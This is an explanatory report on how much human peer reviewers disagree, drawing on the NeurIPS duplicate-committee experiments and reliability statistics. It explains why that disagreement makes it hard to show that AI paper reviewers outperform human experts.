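# Reviewer Disagreement and the Problem of Verifying That AI Reviewers Beat Humans

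## Why does reviewer disagreement make AI reviewers hard to test?

An AI reviewer is a language model, or a software agent built on one, that reads a research paper and produces criticisms, scores or a recommendation to accept or reject. Conferences have begun to use AI reviewers, and in 2026 several research groups reported that the best of them match or beat human experts. That claim is hard to test because human experts disagree so much among themselves. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) notes that NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has twice sent a sample of its submissions to two independent committees, and each time the second committee rejected about half the papers that the first had accepted. When an AI reviewer contradicts a human, either could be wrong, and comparing their verdicts doesn't show which.

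The difficulty of testing AI reviewers matters for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits their developers intend. AI developers expect their systems to produce more of this research than people can check, so other AI systems would have to do much of the checking. Anyone relying on these AI reviewers would want evidence that they are at least as good as the experts they replace.

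### How a conference reviews papers

Machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, which have become very large. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that NeurIPS received 21,575 main-track papers in 2025 and accepted 5,290 (24.5%). ICLR (2026), a conference of similar size, reported 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers. Organisers can't hand-pick reviewers at that scale. The NeurIPS chairs wrote that growth makes less experienced reviewers more likely to handle a paper, and that even experienced ones may struggle with topics too new to have an expert community.

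Several reviewers assess each NeurIPS submission without knowing who wrote it. Under NeurIPS's 2026 handbook, each reviewer describes the paper's strengths and weaknesses, rates it from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, gives it an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), and rates their own confidence. The four criteria require different kinds of judgement. Under the 2026 reviewing guidelines, quality depends mainly on whether the work is technically sound and the evidence supports the claims. Significance depends partly on whether other people are likely to use the results or build on them, which reviewers have to predict.

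The overall scale also leaves room for taste. A 3 (borderline reject) and a 4 (borderline accept) are both for technically solid papers, and the choice between them depends on how the reviewer weighs the reasons to accept against the reasons to reject. Two reviewers can therefore agree on every fact about a paper and still disagree about whether to accept it.

An area chair, a researcher responsible for a batch of papers, reads the reviews and writes a meta-review summarizing the main concerns. The authors reply, and the reviewers and area chair discuss the reply. The area chair then settles on a decision and goes over it with a senior area chair. In NeurIPS's 2026 timetable, this process ran from 29 May to 24 September.

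NeurIPS asks area chairs to give reviewers' comments more weight than their scores, so the decision isn't an average of the scores. *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) told area chairs that their judgement "largely determines our program". It recalled that in 2025 area chairs fought for papers that reviewers disliked, often successfully, and brought down some highly rated papers by pointing out flaws that the reviewers had missed. It also reported that some reviewers raised their scores just to end an argument with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in private. A researcher who later grades an AI reviewer against those scores is therefore relying on some that reflect fatigue rather than the reviewer's opinion of the paper.

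### What an AI reviewer produces

The largest deployment so far was at AAAI-26, another big AI conference, where all 22,977 papers that reached full review got one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues describe the system in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). It converts each paper to text, then assesses its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five stages, with a code interpreter to test mathematics and web search to find earlier work. It then drafts a review, checks the draft for unsupported claims and revises it. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under a dollar a paper. Each review contained a synopsis, strengths, weaknesses and references, but no score or recommendation, so nobody can grade these reviews by comparing them with the conference's decisions.

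Other AI reviewers do give scores, and most tests have focused on those. A score or an accept/reject decision is a verdict on the whole paper, while a criticism is a specific objection to one aspect of it, and a review usually contains several. Kim and colleagues print examples from a human and an AI review of the same paper, which presents a method for simulating molecules. The human wanted a comparison with an established simulation technique. The AI reviewer objected that a central matrix calculation had no safeguard against a known kind of numerical failure, citing lines from the paper's source code and a warning in the software's documentation. These criticisms are largely unrelated, but the two reviews could have carried the same score, and a test based only on scores would have counted them as agreeing.

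The human reviews used for comparison are also less purely human than they were, because some reviewers now use language models. ICML, another large machine learning conference, banned some of its 2026 reviewers from using them and allowed others limited use. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), Dudík reports that 22.5% of the surveyed reviewers under the ban said they had used one anyway. The policy made almost no difference to scores or decisions, but the two groups may have behaved similarly because so many reviewers broke the ban.

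### Five papers, two experts and an AI

Suppose two experts, Ana and Ben, and an AI reviewer each score the same five papers on the NeurIPS scale, and a score of 4 or more means accept.

| Paper | Ana | Ben | AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| E | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The AI reviewer accepts A, B and D, as Ana does, while Ben accepts A, D and E. We can't tell from the scores whether the AI was right about B. Ben may have noticed that B's experiments compare a carefully tuned new method with a badly tuned old one, which Ana and the AI both missed, or he may have misread the paper. Averaging the scores doesn't help much. B averages 3 across the two experts, which is a reject, so the AI looks wrong. A third expert who gave B a 6 would raise the average to 4 and make the AI look right, with no change to the paper or to the AI's review.

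Researchers usually summarise such a table with one of three numbers. Percentage agreement is the simplest. Ana and Ben reach the same verdict on A, C and D, so they agree on 60% of the papers.

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is 0.44 between Ana and Ben, and 0.85 between the AI and Ana. It is close to zero (−0.07) between the AI and Ben, even though they also reach the same verdict on 60% of the papers. Correlation doesn't measure how harshly each reviewer scores. If Ben had scored every paper exactly one point below Ana, their correlation would be 1, even though they never gave a paper the same score.

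Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Ana and Ben each accept three papers in five. If each decided at random at that rate, they would both accept a given paper with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both reject it with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so they would agree with probability 0.52. Their actual agreement of 60% is only slightly better than chance, and kappa is (0.60 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.17. This example is invented, but *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, by Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues, cites a mean kappa of about 0.17 for reviewers of journal manuscripts.

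Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high. Suppose two reviewers each accept five of the same 100 papers, with no overlap. They agree on the 90 papers that both reject. But two people who each rejected 95% of papers at random would agree 90.5% of the time, so kappa is slightly negative, at −0.05. If each reviewer had accepted half the papers and they still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.8. Statisticians call the combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a similar case with a negative kappa, and *High Agreement and High Prevalence* links the effect to outcomes that are very common. For peer review, the low kappa is arguably more useful than the high raw agreement, since the reviewers in the first example don't agree on a single paper to accept. Real conferences also reject most papers.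 An AI reviewer that rejected every paper would have matched about 75% of the NeurIPS decisions in 2025, with a kappa of zero.

### Reliability and validity

All of these numbers compare reviewers with one another and bear on reliability, the share of the variation in scores that would recur if new reviewers judged the same papers. A reliability of 1 means a new panel would reproduce every difference between the papers, while 0 means the differences come entirely from who reviewed which paper. Reliability differs slightly from agreement. If Ben always scores one point below Ana, they never agree exactly but rank the papers the same way. *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)* makes this distinction, defining agreement as identical scores and reliability as the ability to tell subjects apart.

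Scores are valid if they measure what they are meant to measure, such as correctness or importance. They can be reliable without being valid. In the slides for a NeurIPS session, *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025), Khuong, Guyon and colleagues list "decorative math bias" among the known biases of reviewers. If every member of a panel favored needless equations, the panel's scores would be very repeatable, but they would partly reflect the presence of equations. An AI reviewer trained to predict those scores would learn the same bias and do well when tested against them.

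Poor reliability limits validity, because a score that depends mostly on who reviewed the paper can't closely track whether the paper is correct. Averaging over more reviewers reduces this noise but not any bias they share.

### The missing standard

Showing that an AI reviewer is better than human reviewers requires a standard better than those humans, but the usual standard is other humans.

Two AI reviewers can agree with a human equally often even when one is much more accurate than the human and the other is less accurate. Suppose 100 papers each either contain a serious error or don't, and a human reviewer judges 70 of them correctly. One AI reviewer judges 90 correctly, and its mistakes are independent of the human's. The two will agree on about 66 papers: 63 where both are right and 3 where both are wrong. A second AI reviewer judges only 60 correctly, including 48 that the human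 also got right. Both are wrong on 18 papers, so they also agree on 66. Someone who sees only the verdicts would see 66% agreement in both cases. A flawless AI reviewer would agree with this human on only 70 papers, while one that made exactly the same mistakes as the human would agree on all 100.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that AI tools should be compared with the documented performance of human peer review, not with an ideal. That is a sensible bar for deciding whether to deploy them, but it doesn't supply the missing standard, because we still need to know how often each side is right. Another approach is to hold back one human's verdict and test whether the AI or a second human predicts it better. An AI reviewer could do better on this test, which would show that it is a good guide to consensus quality (the average score a paper would get from an unlimited number of human reviewers),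 but the consensus can be wrong.

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (2026), by King and Worthington, faces the same difficulty. It compared reviews of 124 scholarly papers by the model Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 reviews by well-paid human experts, and the AI reviews won on every criterion. The judges were a second AI model, GPT-5.5, and, for a sample of the pairs, former journal editors, none of whom knew which review was which. King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether the AI judge simply preferred AI prose. They checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts and found that the AI made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. This is good evidence that the AI reviews were accurate and that experienced readers liked them. But the AI judge needs validating too, the editors are much the same kind of experts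 as the reviewers, and the study did not measure whether revisions based on the reviews improved the papers.

This problem is less serious if judging a criticism is easier than thinking of it. An editor who would never have spotted a faulty step in a proof may well recognise the fault once a review points to it. In such cases, people can verify that a reviewer is better than they are. This seems less likely to work for judgements of importance, and it can't help with an error that no review mentions.

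Four kinds of evidence could serve as the standard. Human verdicts are the easiest to get, since conferences produce thousands of them, but they contain all the noise described above. Experts can instead answer narrower questions about individual criticisms. Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms on whether each was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. But raters have their own weaknesses. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who spoke at the session that Khuong and colleagues organised, described an experiment in which researchers padded reviews with useless text and raised the average rating from 3.73 to 4.29 on a seven-point scale.

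Shah prefers to test reviewers on papers whose flaws are known in advance, often because researchers planted them, and count how many each reviewer finds. The list of flaws doesn't depend on any reviewer's opinion, but it covers only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant or had already discovered. Later results, such as whether other scientists replicate a finding or use it, most closely match what reviewers are predicting when they rate significance. But these results can take years, and acceptance at a well-known conference may itself bring a paper some of the attention that later looks like proof of its importance.

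## How much do human reviewers disagree?

The two NeurIPS experiments with independent committees, in 2014 and 2021, directly measured the noise in human verdicts.

### Two committees, the same papers

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) describe the first experiment, which they ran as program chairs of the 2014 conference. They picked about 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two committees. They divided the reviewers between the committees at random, and the area chairs by hand so that both committees covered the same range of expertise. The conference accepted a paper if either committee recommended it. Four papers dropped out, leaving 166.

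One committee accepted 43 of these papers and the other accepted 44, but only 22 papers were on both lists. The committees therefore disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%, which was close to the chairs' forecasts of 20% and 25%. Most of the agreement came from the 101 papers that both committees rejected. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, and Eric Price (2014) explained in a blog post shortly after the results came out that this turnover shocked people. Most people he talked to had expected a figure of about 30%.

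The 2014 sample was small, so "half" is a rough figure. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would keep between 38% and about 62% of the accepted papers.

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report the second experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* The conference was more than five times the size of the one in the first experiment. They duplicated a random 10% of submissions and, for each one, recruited two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, whom they split at random between the two copies. The committees didn't know that any paper had a duplicate. When the first reviews came out, 882 of the duplicated papers were still under review.

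| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted (or authors withdrew) | 101 | 580 |
| Share with different decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share expected by chance | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

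The chance figures are calculated as if each committee had accepted papers at random at its own acceptance rate. The committees did about a third better than chance in both years. There is no sign in these numbers that growth made reviewing noisier, as many researchers believed it had.

The 2021 figures have two weaknesses. They count 118 papers as agreements even though the authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews, and excluding those papers raises the disagreement to 26.6%. Some authors also put their effort into the copy with the better scores, which could have created disagreement unrelated to the reviewers. For 50 papers, they replied only to the higher-scoring copy, but only two of those papers were accepted, so this probably didn't change the result much.

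For 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous. An author who saw only one committee's reviews would reasonably have thought the decision was clear.

The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 when the first reviews came out and at 0.586 at the end, so the authors' replies and the discussion barely increased agreement. A correlation this low is enough to produce the headline result by itself. If scores follow a bell curve and two committees' averages correlate at 0.58, about half the papers in one committee's top 22.7% (the average acceptance rate in the experiment) will fall outside the other's top 22.7%.

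### Why stricter standards make decisions more arbitrary

NeurIPS presents most accepted papers as posters and selects a few as spotlights or orals (talks). In 2021, area chairs marked decisions that could move up or down a level. Beygelzimer and colleagues used these marks to work out what would have happened if the conference had been stricter or more generous.

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | Improvement over chance |
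|---|---|---|---|
| Only orals and spotlights | 3.1% | 88.8% | 8% |
| All but the posters marked as able to move down | 16.0% | 63.2% | 25% |
| The actual decisions | 22.7% | 50.6% | 35% |
| Also the rejections marked as able to move up | 34.4% | 42.7% | 35% |

At the top, the two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for orals and spotlights, and only 3 papers were on both lists.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose the first committee scores a paper two standard deviations above average, which puts it in roughly the top 2%. A score that high usually reflects luck as well as quality, so the second committee will tend to score the paper lower. With a correlation of 0.58, its score will on average be only 1.16 standard deviations above average, give or take about 0.8. If the conference accepts 22.7% of papers, the bar is at 0.75 standard deviations and the paper has a 69% chance of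 clearing it again. If the conference accepts 3.1%, the bar is at 1.87 and the chance falls to 19%.

The same arithmetic predicts that about a quarter of one committee's orals and spotlights would appear on the other's list, but only about a tenth did. Very few papers are involved, but there are plausible reasons for a gap. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that chairs choose these papers partly for their interest to a broad audience, which may be more subjective than a score. Strong papers may also differ less in quality than weak ones, which would make the differences harder for reviewers to detect.

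A test of whether an AI reviewer can pick out a conference's spotlights therefore relies on some of the conference's least repeatable decisions.

### How much of a score is personal?

Cortes and Lawrence also estimated what goes into a single reviewer's score. They took about 6,000 scores from 2014, on a scale from 1 to 10, and modelled each as a sum of three parts:

score = shared quality + reviewer offset + personal opinion

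Shared quality is the part of a score that all reviewers of a paper have in common. The reviewer offset is how harsh or generous a reviewer is across all the papers they score. Personal opinion is whatever remains, meaning the reviewer's view of that particular paper. The model estimates variances of 1.28 for shared quality, 0.24 for the reviewer offset and 1.27 for personal opinion.

Taking square roots turns the variances into points on the scale. Papers typically differ from the average by about 1.1 points in shared quality, and personal opinion typically moves a score by another 1.1. A reviewer who happens to like an average paper can therefore easily give it the same score as a paper that reviewers as a whole would put in the top sixth. Reviewers differ less in harshness, by about half a point, and chairs can estimate and subtract these differences because most reviewers score several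 papers. After that correction, half of the remaining variance is personal opinion.

Cortes and Lawrence call the shared part "objective quality", but it would also include any bias that all the reviewers share.

Half may also be too low an estimate for the personal part. If one reviewer's scores have reliability r, the average of k independent reviewers has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

which statisticians call the Spearman–Brown formula. The variances above give r = 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or 0.50, for a single reviewer after subtracting offsets. The average of three such reviewers should then have a reliability of 0.75, and two committees of three should correlate at 0.75. The real committees correlated at 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence compare that 0.55 with the 0.50 and consider the two consistent, but 0.50 is what their model predicts for two single reviewers and not for two committees.

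Their simulation of the conference also predicted more agreement than there was. With three reviewers per paper and half of each score reflecting the reviewer's personal opinion, it predicted that a second committee would keep a little over 60% of the accepted papers. The actual figure was about half, though the sample was so small that the gap could be due to chance. Another possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee influenced one another. The model would have treated any opinion they came to share as part of the paper's quality.

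Running the formula backwards, from the correlation between committees to the reliability of a single reviewer, avoids this problem. Assuming three reviewers on each committee, the 2014 correlation of 0.55 implies a single-reviewer reliability of about 0.29, and the 2021 correlation of 0.575 implies about 0.31. On these figures, roughly 70% of the variation in single scores comes from who did the reviewing.

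### Single reviewers elsewhere

Direct comparisons of single reviewers at other conferences give similar or lower numbers. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compared 112,180 pairs of scores, each pair given to the same ICLR 2026 paper before its authors replied, and found a correlation of 0.18. In a random sample of 60 papers, it was 0.14. Some of these scores may come from AI-generated reviews, because a detection tool labelled 21% of that year's reviews as AI-generated and the number of pairs suggests that they were included. ICLR papers get about four reviews each, so a correlation of 0.18 between single reviewers would give the average of four scores a reliability of about 0.47.

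Agreement was higher at ACL Rolling Review, the system that handles submissions to the main computational linguistics conferences. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) studied 984 of its papers and reports a correlation of 0.312 between human reviewers. That is an average of 0.408 for rejected papers and 0.210 for accepted ones. The difference could easily be chance, although it would make sense for reviewers to agree more about weak papers. Only 26 of the rejected papers had more than one review, and with so few papers, a correlation of 0.408 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.69.

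Reviewer agreement at journals has been studied for longer. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The mean reliability of a single reviewer was 0.34, and the mean kappa was 0.17, which Porsdam Mann and colleagues also cite. The true reliability is probably lower than 0.34, because small studies reported more agreement than large ones. Bornmann and colleagues estimate that the expected reliability falls from 0.40 in a study of 100 manuscripts to 0.34 in one of 500. They suspect that small studies were published only if they found good agreement. When they gave large studies more weight, the mean reliability fell to 0.23.

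The largest body of data comes from research funders, whose reviewers judge proposals rather than finished papers. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single reviewer ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across funders. Averaging the three to five reviews that an application typically received raised it to between 0.50 and 0.65. To reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application. *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) reports a single-reviewer reliability of 0.26, based on 23,414 ratings at the Austrian Science Fund.

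A few grant studies fall well outside this range. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, describes a study in which 43 experienced reviewers scored 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health. The reliability was 0.00, meaning that two reviewers of the same application agreed no more than reviewers of different applications did. But the US government had eventually funded all 25 projects, some after a resubmission, and reliability falls towards zero when applications are all about equally good, even if the reviewers are just as careful. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* notes that several earlier studies with low figures had also used a restricted set of applications, such as the top 18%, and that an analysis of the full range found better reliability.

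At the other extreme, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework* reports very high agreement among the experts who assessed European fellowship and training proposals, even before they met to discuss them. The study suggests that this may partly reflect the high quality of the proposals. If nearly every proposal gets a high score, reviewers' scores will be close whether or not they can tell the proposals apart. Still, *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* lists this study and another with high agreement, along with several that found single-reviewer reliability of about 0.2, so low reliability isn't inevitable.

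Larger panels agree more closely with each other, as the formula predicts. Boudreau also describes a 1981 study that collected about a dozen new reviews for each of 150 proposals on which the US National Science Foundation had already decided. The new average ratings correlated with the original ratings at 0.60 to 0.66. Even so, the new ratings would have reversed the funding decision for 25–30% of the proposals.

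### What are they disagreeing about?

More careful reviewers, or an AI that never tires, could fix disagreement caused by laziness but not disagreement caused by honest differences of opinion. The part of a score that Cortes and Lawrence label personal opinion includes both, along with differences in expertise and the reviewer's mood that day. Separating a reviewer's stable views from their mood would require having the same reviewer score the same paper twice without remembering the first score, and neither NeurIPS experiment did that.

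Reviewers' harshness is the easiest cause of disagreement to isolate, and it accounts for only about 9% of the variance in the 2014 scores. Reviewers' other general characteristics don't seem to matter much either. Hesselberg and colleagues found that sharing a gender reduced disagreement between reviewers by about 2%, and that a wider mix of ages increased it by about 1%.

Carelessness surely causes some of the disagreement. At NeurIPS 2014, late reviews were shorter and more generous, and their writers were less confident, although the experiment was too small to show whether this affected agreement between the committees. In the Norwegian data, reviewers who had to examine an application in depth disagreed only about 6% less than ordinary panel members, despite doing much more work. Boudreau's survey of experiments at journals found that payments and shorter deadlines made reviewers faster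 without changing what they recommended, and that training, feedback and mentoring did little for the quality of reviews. If most disagreement came from misreadings that authors could clear up in a reply, agreement between the two committees at NeurIPS 2021 should have risen more during discussion than from 0.575 to 0.586.

Some disagreement is about what the scores mean. In *Grant Peer Review*, Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015) showed a short training video to some of 75 public health professors, then asked all of them to score brief summary descriptions. Those who watched the video agreed more with one another and matched the intended scores more often. This shows that people can learn to use a scale more consistently when the description tells them what they are looking at, but reviewers of a real paper must first decide which description fits it.

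Hesselberg and colleagues found that hand-picked specialists disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, though the researchers had predicted the opposite. One explanation is that specialists know different things. Boudreau describes an experiment that randomly varied how close a proposal was to the reviewer's own field. Even though all of the reviewers were qualified, small differences in closeness shifted scores by nearly a point, enough to change the ranking substantially.

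It is less clear whether reviewers agree more in some fields than in others. The humanities had the most disagreement in Norway but the best reliability in Austria, and Bornmann and colleagues found no effect of discipline on agreement among journal reviewers.

Reviewers can also agree on what a paper contains but disagree about how much it matters. In 2014, NeurIPS asked reviewers to say, separately from their overall score, whether a paper might have a major impact. The two committees' answers correlated at only 0.27, compared with 0.55 for the overall score. Some of that gap arises because the impact question offered only two answers, and a coarse scale lowers correlations. But the gap also fits the idea that reviewers find it harder to agree on a paper's future influence than on its technical quality. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers also give different weights to rigour, clarity,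 originality and significance in their overall scores. If so, scoring each criterion separately would remove some of the inconsistency, but someone would still have to choose the weights.

Reviewers also differ in what they consider worth raising. In the 2021 experiment, one committee flagged 23 papers for ethical review and the other flagged 22, with only 3 in common.

Beygelzimer and colleagues report a survey they ran with others, asking NeurIPS 2021 authors to rank their own submissions by scientific contribution. Co-authors who had written several papers together disagreed about which of two was better about a third of the time, even though they knew the papers far better than any reviewer. Ranking at random would have produced disagreement half the time. Under the usual assumption that scores are normally distributed, disagreeing a third of the time corresponds to a correlation of 0.5,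 while two reviewers whose scores correlate at 0.3 would order a pair of papers differently about 40% of the time.

Co-authors are thus only slightly more consistent than two strangers reviewing for a conference. Their disagreement seems unlikely to come from ignorance of the work or hurried reading. They may have favoured the papers they had put the most effort into, and one team's papers are probably closer in quality than two random submissions, which makes them harder to rank. Even so, more diligent reviewing seems unlikely to bring agreement anywhere near 1. The same survey found that when a conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author thought the rejected one was better about a third of the time.

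### Weak papers and borderline papers

Defenders of peer review argue that these experiments test it against too high a standard. Boudreau concludes that review is better at filtering out poor submissions than at ranking good ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude much the same about NeurIPS 2014, partly because review scores weakly predicted later citations for rejected papers and did not predict them at all for accepted ones.

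The committees' decisions alone can't establish this. In 2021, a paper that one committee rejected had a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other, compared with 22.7% if the other committee had chosen at random. This improvement over chance, about 35%, is the same as among the accepted papers. Price showed that very different explanations of where the randomness lies can fit the decisions. The 2014 result fits a model in which half of all submissions are certain to be rejected and a coin flip decides each of the rest. It fits almost as well if 7% are certain to be accepted and acceptance is random for the other 93%, with no clear rejections.

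The effect of selectivity is better evidence. When the acceptance bar was raised into the strongest papers, the committees went from 35% better than chance to 8%, while lowering it made no difference. This suggests that reviewers are better at separating weak papers from decent ones than good papers from excellent ones. An AI reviewer could therefore look good or bad depending on which papers a test includes, since almost any competent reviewer will agree with the humans on hopeless submissions.

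The other defence is that many of the split decisions were not real disagreements. Beygelzimer and colleagues recalculated the 2021 result using the area chairs' marks. They counted two committees as agreeing if the one that accepted the paper was willing to see it rejected, or the one that rejected it was willing to see it accepted. Disagreement fell from 23.0% to 16.0%, which removes about 60 of the 203 split decisions. In the remaining 140 or so, neither committee had signalled that it would accept the other's decision. The 16.0% also can't be compared with the 35.1% expected by chance, because the looser definition of agreement would lower that figure too.

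After NeurIPS released the decisions, the organisers showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked what they thought. They received answers on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the answers, the chair said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in only 7% the chair thought the other committee had been right. Chairs who answered may have been more diligent than average, and people don't readily admit mistakes, so 7% is probably an underestimate. But since chairs stood by their decision in nearly half of the answers, even after seeing the opposing reviews, many of these disagreements must be more than oversights.

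Some researchers think that reviewers ought to disagree. Bornmann and colleagues quote the view that too much agreement is a sign of redundant reviewers. An editor who picks a generalist and a specialist will get less agreement and perhaps a better decision. Cortes and Lawrence write that if a committee is going to make mistakes, it may be better to make them inconsistently, so that no type of paper is always rejected. These are good reasons not to treat agreement as the goal, but conflicting verdicts are still hard to use as an answer key.

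The chairs' feedback also included cases in which one committee found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or earlier work that was too similar. In these cases one committee had done a better job, and an AI reviewer that reliably caught such problems would have a strong claim to be better than the humans who missed them. But Beygelzimer and colleagues don't say how many of the 203 papers were like this, and these cases can't be distinguished from differences of taste by the accept and reject decisions alone.

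## How high could a perfect AI reviewer score against human verdicts?

Even an AI reviewer that judged every paper perfectly would often disagree with human verdicts, because it couldn't predict which reviewers a paper would get or what they would overlook. The highest agreement an AI could reach with a human reviewer is still above the agreement between two humans, which researchers often treat as the limit. An AI that only matches human agreement may therefore be far from perfect.

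### Why the ceiling is a square root

Suppose that each reviewer's score has two parts:

score = consensus quality + noise

Noise is the difference between one reviewer's score and the average score from an unlimited number of reviewers. It includes the effects of taste, mood and misreadings. We assume that noise is independent, so knowing one reviewer's noise on a paper would not help predict the paper's consensus quality or another reviewer's noise. Cortes and Lawrence fitted this model to the 2014 scores after subtracting each reviewer's general harshness or generosity.

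Suppose the scores are scaled to have a variance of 1. Let r be the part of that variance that comes from consensus quality, so the remaining 1 − r is noise. A correlation is the covariance of two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. Two reviewers' scores share only consensus quality, so their covariance is r. Both standard deviations are 1, so their correlation is also r.

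Now replace one reviewer with a perfect judge that gives every paper exactly its consensus quality. Its covariance with the remaining reviewer is still r, but its scores contain no noise, so their standard deviation is √r. The correlation is therefore

r / √r = √r

If two humans correlate at 0.30, the perfect judge correlates with either of them at about 0.55, which is the agreement ceiling. Two humans agree less because both add noise, while the perfect judge adds none.

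If an imperfect AI's errors are independent of the reviewer's noise, its correlation with the reviewer is √r times its correlation with consensus quality. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling* uses the same rule in chemistry. In its simulation, two methods that correlated with their target at 0.9 and 0.8 correlated with each other at 0.72 on average, which is 0.9 × 0.8. A typical reviewer correlates with consensus quality at 0.55, so an AI that correlates with reviewers at 0.30 (0.55 × 0.55) is about as good as one reviewer at judging consensus quality.

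People in machine learning often mistakenly assume that a model can't agree with humans more than humans agree with each other. To test this, *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) simulated two people who sort items into two categories with considerable randomness, then trained a simple model on 1,000 of these labels. The two simulated people agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.16, while the model agreed with them at about 0.35, close to the ceiling of 0.40 (the square root of 0.16). The model did well because training on many noisy labels averages out much of their noise, and an AI trained on thousands of old reviews might benefit in the same way. The paper also cites an earlier survey that found 20 real systems that agreed with people better than the people agreed with each other.

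*DeepInstructor* (2026) compares human peer reviewers with each other by treating one reviewer of each paper as the AI and another as the human standard. It finds a rank correlation of 0.18 across 112,001 pairs, which is what an AI as good as one reviewer should score. A perfect judge should score about 0.42.

*DeepInstructor* concludes that correlation is a poor measure here because 80% of the pairs were within two points of each other, but a measure that lenient can make noisy scores look consistent. When two reviewers correlate at 0.18, the average squared difference between their scores is 1.64 times the variance of the scores. If an AI gave every paper the average score, its average squared difference from a reviewer's scores would equal the variance, so it would look better than a second human on this measure without reading any of the papers.

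### Averaging several reviewers

Averaging the scores of several reviewers raises the ceiling. With k reviewers, the variance from consensus quality is still r, but the variance from noise falls to (1 − r)/k. The reliability of the average is the consensus part divided by the total:

r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The right-hand side is the Spearman–Brown formula from the previous section, and its square root is the ceiling for an AI. If two reviewers correlate at 0.30, the formula gives these figures.

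| Reviewers averaged | Reliability of the average | Perfect judge's correlation with the average | One more human's correlation with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

The last column matters because it's easy to compare an AI with the wrong human figure. An AI that correlates at 0.38 with the average of three reviewers looks better than a human if the comparison is the 0.30 correlation between two reviewers. But another human reviewer would correlate at 0.41 with that same average, so the AI is slightly worse than a reviewer.

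Averaging has diminishing returns. Going from one reviewer to three raises the ceiling by 0.20, but going from ten to twenty raises it by only 0.05. Testing on more papers doesn't raise the ceiling, and only gives a more precise estimate of a correlation that is too low. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* points out that errors of observation lower a correlation, and that merely collecting more observations doesn't remove the difference.

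### The ceiling at NeurIPS

The ceiling depends on r. In the 2014 NeurIPS data, r is 0.50 when estimated from the fitted variances and about 0.29 when estimated from the correlation between the committees.

This gap is too large to attribute to chance. Cortes and Lawrence report a standard error of 0.065 for the committees' correlation of 0.55, so the 0.75 predicted from the variances is about three standard errors too high. The 0.29 figure seems the better estimate because the committees worked separately, but it is still imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the committees' correlation is about 0.42 to 0.68, which corresponds to about 0.19 to 0.41 for single reviewers.

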